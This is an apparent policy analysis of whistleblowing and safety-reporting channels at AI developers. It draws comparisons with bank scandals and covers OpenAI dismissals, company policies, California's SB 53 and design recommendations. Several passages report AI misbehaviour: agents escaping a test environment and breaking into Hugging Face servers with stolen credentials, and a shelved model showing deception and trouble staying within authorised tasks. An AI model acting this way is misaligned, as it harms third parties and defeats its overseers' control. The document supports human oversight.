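When an AI developer hears a safety concern and carries on, that alone does not show that its reporting channel has failed. An outsider would need to know whether the decision-makers examined the concern and what reasons they gave for rejecting it. The same was true of Paul Moore's dispute with HBOS.

Another difference is that very few people at an AI developer may know about a particular danger, such as a weakness in a new model's safeguards. All of them may keep quiet, which was hardly possible among the thousands of witnesses at Wells Fargo. Anonymity also offers little protection in such a small group. Silence could therefore do more damage at an AI developer than it did at the banks. However, a researcher whom competitors want to hire has less to fear from dismissal than a teller does.

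AI developers also have better reasons for secrecy than banks do. A bank has no honest reason to hide fake accounts, but an AI developer that publishes how its models work or where its defences are weak may help thieves and hostile governments. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A strict confidentiality rule at an AI developer is therefore weak evidence of a cover-up. But it also makes outsiders less likely to learn of misconduct, and Wells Fargo, Commonwealth Bank and TD Bank acted only once outsiders knew what was going on.

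Finally, the leaders of AI companies often discuss the dangers of their products in public. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he wants "to prevent a race into unmonitorability", in which companies build systems whose reasoning people cannot follow. Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its own documentation describes as harder to monitor. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and was writing as a critic. OpenAI's leaders may have thought the loss of monitorability was small or worth accepting, but they plainly did not need an internal report to learn about it.

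Stumpf also knew about the dismissals at Wells Fargo and disagreed about what they meant, so this last difference is one of degree. The difference suggests that warnings at an AI developer are most likely to fail at the final stage, when a decision-maker understands the concern but has a commercial reason to reject it.

### The warning before the Hugging Face breach

The closest known parallel to the banks is an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company revealed that a group of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code, to look for information they needed for a task.

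Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. This account appears in a letter that twenty Democratic House members sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, notes that the letter takes the account from the *New York Times*.

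If the account is accurate, noticing, reporting and escalation all worked. Two people were enough, nobody had to find a pattern in hundreds of files, and the warning concerned a gap in monitoring that the executives could have checked at the time. The executives rejected the warning for a commercial reason, much as TD Bank's executives turned down better monitoring to keep within a flat budget.

The executives' full reasons are not public, and the warning may have seemed less decisive at the time than it does in hindsight. Employees at a company this size probably raise many concerns about testing, and most are never confirmed by a breach. But there is some evidence that better monitoring would have helped. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay may overstate how well the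 monitors would have worked, since OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong.

On 31 August, OpenAI had also answered an earlier letter about the breach from Representative Greg Casar of Texas. According to the lawmakers, that reply did not mention the employees' warnings. Like the Wells Fargo directors at their May 2015 briefing, lawmakers depend heavily on what a company chooses to tell them.

### The dismissals of October 2026

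On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

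OpenAI did not say what the information was or who had received it. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Bloomberg reported that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. OpenAI could legitimately keep either secret, and a leak could harm the company whatever the motive.

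A week later, on 8 October, the three published a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied telling *The Information*, a news site, about concerns that the new Astra model would be hard to monitor. They also denied acting improperly in their dealings with METR, and said they feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting what outside auditors could see.

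Each of them also described on social media the reason OpenAI had given for the dismissal. The details below come from Forlini, from Koch and from ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

| | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been trying to get IT to remove access she no longer needed, opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |
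| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on a commitment between companies and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

Korbak said he received his reason verbally, never in writing. Balesni believed the real reason was that they had put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed. It said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and praised their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) adds that the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and agreed with the three about keeping advanced models monitorable. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations,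 but did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach.

According to reports later in the month, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, in which they had turned on disappearing messages. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, so the setting is poor evidence of a leak, but it also removes messages that might have cleared the researchers.

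The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI gave the three people different reasons, which could mean that it was looking for pretexts or that they had done different things. Korbak's case is the most troubling, if his account is accurate, because the company had assigned him to talk to the organisation it then blamed him for talking to. But someone assigned to talk to an auditor can still share information he has no authority to share. As with the Wells Fargo cases, the most useful evidence would be whether colleagues who dealt with outside organisations in the same way kept their jobs.

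Casar said early on that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, was more cautious. He explained that existing law protects employees in California who report to the government or inside the company, but not those who give information to private organisations or the press. He thought it probably shouldn't protect them, but added that this did not make the dismissals right. Bullock's point is strong, because a company could hardly keep secrets if each employee could decide which outsiders should know them. But it does not address Korbak's claim that the company had chosen the outsider he was speaking to.

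Nothing published shows that the three reported a specific danger and that OpenAI ignored it, which also makes the case less like Wells Fargo. Balesni says he had worked with senior executives and the board on keeping AI reasoning comprehensible, so he had access to the decision-makers. The dismissals are therefore better evidence about fear among employees than about whether concerns reach senior management. The three say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which may be true even if OpenAI had good, undisclosed grounds for the dismissals.

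Fear could be especially damaging here because it is about talking to auditors. On 12 September Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea, and two days before the dismissals became public, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. After the breach, OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research only six days inside the company, and drew criticism for it. Evaluators with limited time depend on employees to show them where to look, and employees will be reluctant to do so if they cannot tell which conversations might get them fired.

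In their October letter, the twenty lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted answers by 13 November. According to the letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The lawmakers wanted the pause to last until independent oversight was in place.

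### A release that OpenAI stopped

The best evidence against the comparison also comes from OpenAI. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (KOA, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's safety standards. The problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

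In this case, an internal warning reached people with authority, and they gave up a planned product launch because of it. Wells Fargo's retail business did nothing comparable before newspapers and courts became involved. The decision shows that commercial pressure does not always defeat safety staff.

However, the warning came from tests OpenAI runs before a release. The company had standards to compare the results with and a senior official responsible for the outcome. An employee who notices something the tests don't cover has none of these advantages and must first persuade someone that it deserves attention. The two employees who criticised the monitoring were in that position, since they were questioning the testing itself.

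OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny by then. It had spent the summer answering questions about the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, and releasing a model that had failed its own safety tests would have been hard to defend. The company may have learned from the breach, or outside pressure may have contributed to the decision. We can't tell from this one decision whether OpenAI would have done the same a year earlier.

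OpenAI also lost a moderate amount by stopping. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost weeks rather than a line of business. Wells Fargo's executives expected to lose far more by giving up the sales goals.

### Concerns that are no secret

Some AI employees are asking for changes that would cost far more than delaying one model. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, David Robinson, who was leaving OpenAI after three and a half years in safety work, called the company's culture "broken". According to KOA, he argued that safety controls fail repeatedly across the industry and that AI models need safety measures as strict as those at nuclear power plants. His view carries some weight because he worked inside the company, but it is a general judgment about its culture. The failures matter even if he is wrong about OpenAI's motives.

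*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

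The report describes people arguing about the danger among themselves, and executives who know about it. That is some evidence that silence isn't the main problem at these companies. But "many" is vague, and the employees most willing to talk to reporters may be the most worried. People can also debate a general fear openly and still keep quiet about a particular flaw, and open debate may strengthen the bystander effect.

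OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Neither company promised to stop training, which is what the most worried of these employees want.

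## Reporting policies and legal protection at AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose employees voiced these fears, were the first two large AI developers to publish rules for raising safety concerns. OpenAI published its rules first, in October 2024, a few months after the press revealed how its exit agreements silenced departing staff. It issued a revised *Raising Concerns Policy* on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

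### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's reporting policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who works for the company. It covers two kinds of concern. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering people at work. An "AI safety concern" is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. Examples include weak monitoring, gaps in the process for launching a model, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for testing models and for the safeguards each level of risk requires. Two employees' warning about poor monitoring during tests, which they gave before the Hugging Face breach, would have qualified as an AI safety concern.

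OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, compliance, human resources, the legal department, security investigators or the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline the company opened in April 2024. The company prefers them to raise safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions, because judging such a concern takes a lot of background knowledge. But anyone who is uncomfortable with that, or thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance runs the line and can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter.

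OpenAI handles the two kinds of concern differently once they arrive.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles it | Compliance, employee relations or security staff | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
| What they try to find out | Whether somebody broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Deadlines | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, an update within 30 days | None stated |
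| Who else may hear of it | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

Under the policy, a safety review is not a formal investigation. This makes some sense, because no investigator can establish whether a release has a 10% or a 1% chance of causing serious harm. But compliance can find out who made the decision and what they knew. The review should identify any concern that never reached those people.

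The policy is less useful when executives have heard a concern and rejected it. Compliance may then conclude that the appropriate people have made a business decision, and close the matter. It can also send the concern to the board's committee, but the policy doesn't require this, however serious the risk. Wells Fargo's auditors similarly rated a process "Effective" without asking why it kept catching so many people.

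OpenAI's policy requires managers to "promptly escalate issues through the appropriate reporting pathways". It doesn't define which issues these are, so a manager who hears a worry in a launch meeting has to decide whether it is an issue or just an opinion. OpenAI also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it in good faith, with sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, disagreement alone does not mean, under the policy, that something has gone wrong. This is fair advice in a company where people argue about risk every day, but it may also discourage employees who already feel that it isn't their place to object.

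OpenAI prohibits retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, which it defines as having a reasonable belief. The ban covers subtle retaliation such as isolating someone, and employees who retaliate can lose their jobs. However, it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager who gives a critic a bad review can claim that exclusion. The company may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after some misconduct investigations, chiefly those into harassment, discrimination or retaliation, but the policy doesn't offer this check to people who raise safety concerns.

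Staff may report to any government authority or to Congress without telling the company first. Outside the European Union, the policy does not protect staff who go to a journalist or a private safety organisation, and it lists media leaks and the use of unauthorised communication channels as misconduct. OpenAI's announcement of the policy (2026) adds that, because the technology is important to national security, staff still may not reveal trade secrets except in disclosures that the law protects. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were accused of breaking this kind of rule, which they deny.

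### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's published policy covers much less. It deals with suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic published the reporting policy in December 2025 and posted an update on 24 March 2026. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, reviewed the first version in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) and noted that Anthropic handled other misconduct and violations of law under policies it had not made public.

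A danger that the framework doesn't address therefore falls outside the December policy. Staff can raise it elsewhere, since Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. But a suggestion forum is a weak channel for someone who believes a release should not go ahead.

Under the December version, anonymous reports went through an outside vendor's system to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. He understood the framework and had the authority to act, but he was also responsible for carrying it out, so a report that Anthropic had breached it could easily be a criticism of his own work. Reports about his conduct went to the company's president, another executive. Wells Fargo's experience suggests that letting reports bypass management and go to the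 directors would be safer.

Much of the public information on the other companies comes from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. It gathered the companies' published documents and press reports of past whistleblowing cases, and sent the companies a survey. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered the survey's questions on whistleblowing. Their answers date from 2025, before OpenAI's revision. Meta's answers are missing, so its column below is based on its code of conduct.

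| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules in late 2025 | Full policy | Partial policy from December | Google's general code of conduct | General code of conduct | No policy |
| Covers safety concerns that break no rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No, only violations of law |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards | Offers an integrity line | Yes, but no safeguards specified |
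| Penalties for people who retaliate | Specified | Specified | Specified | General ban on retaliation | None specified |

All four respondents said they protect people who report in good faith, even if they aren't certain they are right. None had a written remedy, such as compensation or reinstatement, for someone who suffers retaliation. An employee could therefore read that a manager who retaliated against her might be punished, but not what the company would do to help her.

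Meta's code mentions a separate whistleblower policy, but the Future of Life Institute could not find a public copy. xAI had said publicly that its staff could tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but in the survey it selected only violations of law as covered by its policy. An xAI engineer worried about a legal but dangerous release would have had little reason to expect protection.

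### What the outside ratings can measure

Companies report on themselves in surveys such as the Future of Life Institute's, and some of their answers look generous. All four respondents chose the best available answer when they said that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers independently and hire outside experts without approval. OpenAI also said that it fully protected external disclosures. The question gave journalists and civil-society groups as examples, but OpenAI's note to its answer mentions only government agencies. Google DeepMind said it had a public whistleblowing policy and pointed to Google's code of conduct, which the institute did not accept as one.

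Google's case is a good reason not to rely on the survey alone. Google DeepMind ticked every kind of concern on the survey's list, including misleading statements about what its AI can do. Yet according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, Google ranked among the bottom three in an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands. The two assessments may have looked at different documents.

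AIWI's own rating covers what companies publish and deliberately leaves out quality. A company reaches the first level by publishing its policy, and the second by publishing evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports received and resolved, complaints of retaliation, and the share of reporters who later left the company. AIWI launched its campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories. By that December, OpenAI and Anthropic had published their policies, while Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral had published none or only fragments of theirs. No company had reached the second level. Anthropic had committed to monitoring and reviewing its system, but not to publishing the results.

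Neither organisation can observe how a company treats an employee's report. The Future of Life Institute's collection of press reports comes closest, but it includes only disputes that became public, so a developer that quietly ignored every concern could have a clean record. Published statistics would be better evidence, but even these would need a comparison with similar employees who had not reported anything.

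There are some signs that staff don't trust their reporting channels. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know or understand their company's system. One person wrote that it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more suspicious than their colleagues. Karl Koch, its founder, told Transformer in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company had answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

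AIWI also cites two American figures to show why internal channels matter. Of the people who won awards from the SEC in 2021 for exposing wrongdoing, 75% had first raised the matter internally. Of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented, 95% involved people who had done so. If the 75% held for everyone who reports to the SEC, internal reporters would suffer retaliation

(0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6

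times as often as those who went straight to the regulator. The two figures describe different groups, so the six is only illustrative. The direction is believable, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. Companies that want to hear concerns first are asking their staff to take the riskier route.

### California's law

A company can change its policy at any time, so employees also need protection that their employer can't withdraw. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and forbids developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate the problem.

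SB 53 protects reports that a company has violated the act's own rules on frontier AI, and reports that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law is unusual in that the second kind of report requires no violation of any law, but the threshold is high. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. An engineer who reasonably expects a model to contribute to 40 deaths, or to break into another company's servers and cause $100 million in damage, would not meet that threshold.

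The engineer may still be able to report a violation without estimating how many people might die. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so skipping a test that the framework promises breaks the law. The more precise a company makes its framework, the more violations its staff can safely report.

The law also limits who can use it. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A member of a safety team clearly qualifies. A salesperson who learns how a customer is misusing a model probably does not, and neither does an outside contractor who tests it. A similar definition at Wells Fargo would have protected the risk department but not the tellers.

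Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. They must send the reporting employee monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), they must give quarterly summaries of reports and responses to their officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing.

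These duties fill two gaps in OpenAI's policy, whose main text sets no schedule for updates on safety concerns and lets compliance decide whether to tell the board about them. They also address the problem of staff who stop reporting because they never learn what happened after they reported. A board could still overlook a quarterly summary, as Wells Fargo's audit committee received quarterly papers for years and missed what was in them. But a developer will have far fewer reports than a bank with 6,000 branches, so each one should be easier to notice.

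Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages, court orders and their lawyers' fees, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. From 2027, the attorney general must also produce an anonymized, aggregated report each year on covered employees' disclosures to the office. These will be the first regular figures on AI whistleblowing from outside the companies, but they won't include concerns that employees raise only within their company.

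### Whether California's protection is too narrow

Critics say California's legislature conceded too much. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards critics had sought. According to Transformer, SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had defined employees more broadly and set a lower bar for the information they could disclose.

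Supporters had practical reasons to accept a narrower law. The wider bill had failed, and AI companies had fought it. None of these companies openly opposed SB 53, and Anthropic supported it. Several industry groups did oppose it, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The governor might not have signed a bill with a broader definition.

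The companies' main objection to whistleblower laws has been secrecy. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. The worry is reasonable, but it only supports limiting who may receive the information. It is no reason to exclude a salesperson who wants to tell compliance or the attorney general, because the secret would be as safe as if any other employee had reported it.

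Transformer mentions a different fear among executives, that such laws could make their companies unmanageable. Every protected employee who reports a danger and later loses her job has a possible lawsuit, and at a company where people routinely discuss dangers, that could be most of the staff. Covering only risk specialists limits the number of disputes, but so does a high threshold of harm, and it isn't obvious that the law needed both. The restriction to risk specialists seems worse, because it excludes employees who have seen a real catastrophic risk but work in other roles.

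### Europe, New York, Illinois and Congress

The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects a much wider group. OpenAI's appendix for EU countries lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and volunteers, among others. Unlike SB 53, which does not protect employees who go to the press, the directive protects public disclosure in some circumstances, for instance if the whistleblower reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if nobody took appropriate action after an earlier report.

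However, the directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law, so a serious risk alone is not enough. The EU's AI Act narrows this gap by extending the directive to violations of the act itself from August 2026, and by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. An employee who reports that a company has ignored such a risk may therefore be reporting a breach, and OpenAI's appendix covers reports where it is unclear how the law applies. In November 2025 the EU also opened a secure tool for reporting concerns about AI. A researcher in San Francisco could presumably use it, but might find it hard to enforce European protection against an American employer.

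New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares them with California's and describes all three as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These duties fall mainly on companies, but they indirectly help employees, who have more rules whose violation they can report.

For a risk that breaks no law, the general whistleblower statutes in New York and Illinois matter more. Sayidali and colleagues note that New York's, unlike most state laws, goes beyond legal violations. It also covers a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and Illinois has had a similar provision since January 2025. Neither statute requires a risk of 50 deaths or limits protection to employees who work in risk management. An AI engineer in Manhattan may therefore have broader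 protection than one in San Francisco, where far more AI engineers work.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply a test like New York's nationwide. It would protect AI workers who warn their employer or the government of a substantial and specific danger to national security, health or safety. It would also stop employers from forcing such disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, and extended them to contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also has a whistleblower section.

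None of the three had become law by late August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December. Since 1989, bank employees have had comparable protection when they report a specific public danger to the authorities.

The danger test also has limits. Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. But the danger must be specific. A warning that a particular model can escape its test environment would probably qualify, but David Robinson's complaint that OpenAI's safety culture is "broken" probably would not. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that more exotic risks, such as overly persuasive AI systems, might not clearly count as public health matters either.

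Koch runs AIWI, was one of Sayidali's co-authors and helped write the *Fortune* essay on OpenAI's dismissals, so agreement among these three sources does not amount to three independent opinions. His criticisms are specific and mostly easy to check against the texts.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred promises to new rules. On 29 September 2026, the president and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

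1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

The design resembles banks' three lines of defence, with an outside check added. The outside evaluator is the most valuable part if it gathers its own information. Wells Fargo's directors also heard from several departments, but some of those had relied on one another's conclusions.

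None of the four layers is a channel for employees. A worried engineer would have to persuade the internal team or the evaluator to take up her concern, and the accord gives her no protection if she tries. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. An employee who reports only that her company has ignored the accord is therefore not reporting a violation of law. She might have a better claim if a listed company such as Google or Meta had misled its investors about an audit, because securities law would then apply.

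Koch and his co-authors doubt that a company will volunteer what outsiders need to know. They point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face announced it, and kept another incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." An evaluator with steady access might have learned of both incidents much earlier. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law, but until then, each company can decide how much its evaluator sees.

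## How to design reporting so that safety concerns reach decision-makers

The White House accord and California's law both allow an AI developer to build a better reporting system than they call for. Most of the research on what works comes from ordinary companies, where staff mainly report harassment, theft and fraud. Nobody has published a test of a complete system at an AI developer, so the case for several measures rests on how the banks failed and on practice in other dangerous industries.

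### Getting people to report

A researcher who thinks a lawful release is dangerous may assume that the hotline is only for reporting misconduct. The developer can correct this by accepting reports from anyone who believes that an AI system, or a decision about one, could cause serious harm. Managers may object that everyday disagreements would all become cases. To limit this, the developer can ask on the reporting form which decision the reporter wants reconsidered and what evidence would settle the matter. People with general worries about the company's culture will struggle to answer these questions, so the developer has to use staff surveys to learn about those worries.

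Contractors who test models should also be able to use the reporting channel, since they may be the first to see a dangerous result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that this costs more, because developers may need additional channels and legal arrangements for outsiders.

Safety concerns also need their own queue. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million hotline reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. The law requires these companies to accept reports about accounting, but only 0.7% of the reports concerned accounting or finance, while 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as harassment. On a general hotline, a warning about a model could end up with someone who mostly handles personnel complaints.

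A single reporting route fails if it leads to the person being reported, so staff should be able to go to a manager, a concerns officer outside the product teams, an anonymous line or a member of the board's safety committee. Extra routes also help when one breaks. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested the hotlines of nearly 250 large US companies and found that a fifth had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line or a web link that led nowhere. One company's anonymous email address accepted messages only from staff accounts. With several routes, reports end up in different places, so the company has to collect them in one log.

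Hotline software can give an anonymous reporter a case number, which she uses to log in, read investigators' questions and reply. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous. Of the employees whose names were public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under duress or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

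At an AI developer, colleagues may easily guess who complained. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which concerns a possible government project to build very advanced AI, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests letting a surrogate argue the case so that the dissenter need not appear. People may still guess who complained, so the concerns officer should also check for retaliation for a year afterwards by comparing the reviews and assignments of anyone likely to be suspected with those of similar colleagues.

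Employees who never hear back conclude that reporting is pointless. A reporter should get an answer before the decision she is questioning takes effect, or within two weeks if the decision has no date. A thirty-day deadline is no use if the launch is in seven days. Soltes notes that companies often refuse to tell a reporter how a misconduct case ended, partly to protect the privacy of the accused. Safety concerns usually don't involve an accused person, so the company can tell the reporter much more. However, a hurried reviewer may meet the deadline by sending a polite reply without investigating the concern.

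Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), gives figures from an earlier version of the study. Companies whose hotline use was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies differ) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over the following three years. The study found no sign that busy hotlines went with more reports to regulators. This evidence should reassure any executives who fear a busy hotline because courts can demand its records and because employees about to lose their jobs may file complaints to protect themselves.

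The link between more reports and fewer lawsuits does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and get sued less. However, companies with more misconduct should have more reports and more lawsuits, which would produce the opposite correlation. For an AI developer, the study mainly removes a reason to discourage reports. It can't show whether a hotline would help avert a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

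### Recognising what reports have in common

Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home-security company, whose investigators found that more than seven hotline calls over two years could have led them to the same theft scheme. The scheme cost ADT more than $100,000. The manager thought properly investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

An AI developer should keep a central log of safety concerns so that reports can be compared. The log should include every concern, however it was raised, along with objections from launch meetings and findings from outside evaluators. Each entry should include the model, the test or safeguard involved, the deadline people were working to and the outcome. At Wells Fargo, several departments each held some information of this kind, but nobody combined it.

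Every month, two or three people from outside the product line should read the whole log and look for common causes. Suppose researchers on three models complain, months apart, that they had too little time for a test. Each team leader can give a good reason, but someone who reads all three complaints can ask who sets the release dates and recommend a minimum testing period. The reviewers should not answer to whoever sets those dates. They also need technical knowledge, so researchers from unrelated teams could take turns.

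An AI developer may receive too few reports for a central log to show a trend, and a serious concern should never wait for a second one like it. The log also creates a security risk because it lists the company's weaknesses in one place. Keeping entries short and storing the technical details in restricted files makes the log less useful to a thief. Short entries do not help with lawsuits, though, and some lawyers will advise keeping no log at all. Without one, the directors could not check whether the same problem keeps returning. There is no good study of how much a central log helps, but it is cheap to keep, and the ADT case suggests that going without one can be harmful.

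### Passing concerns upward

People at Wells Fargo softened or deleted facts on the way to the directors, and each of them could call it editing. Written thresholds that trigger escalation automatically leave less to their discretion. For example, the log's software could notify the chief safety officer and the board's safety committee at once of:

- any concern about a dangerous-capability test or a safeguard, if the release is less than 14 days away
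- three concerns about the same test, safeguard or deadline within six months
- any concern about the conduct of a senior executive
- any concern that nobody has answered by its deadline

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends requiring staff to report a dangerous capability well before it reaches the level that requires work to stop, so that leaders have time to respond. She also describes CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. This is evidence that a dedicated channel can be fast, though it doesn't show that anyone made better decisions as a result.

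Staff may learn to describe a concern so that it falls just short of the threshold for escalation, and managers may set thresholds that hardly anything meets, as Wells Fargo's retail business did with its monitoring. The board should therefore set the thresholds, and internal auditors should read a sample of the cases that fell short.

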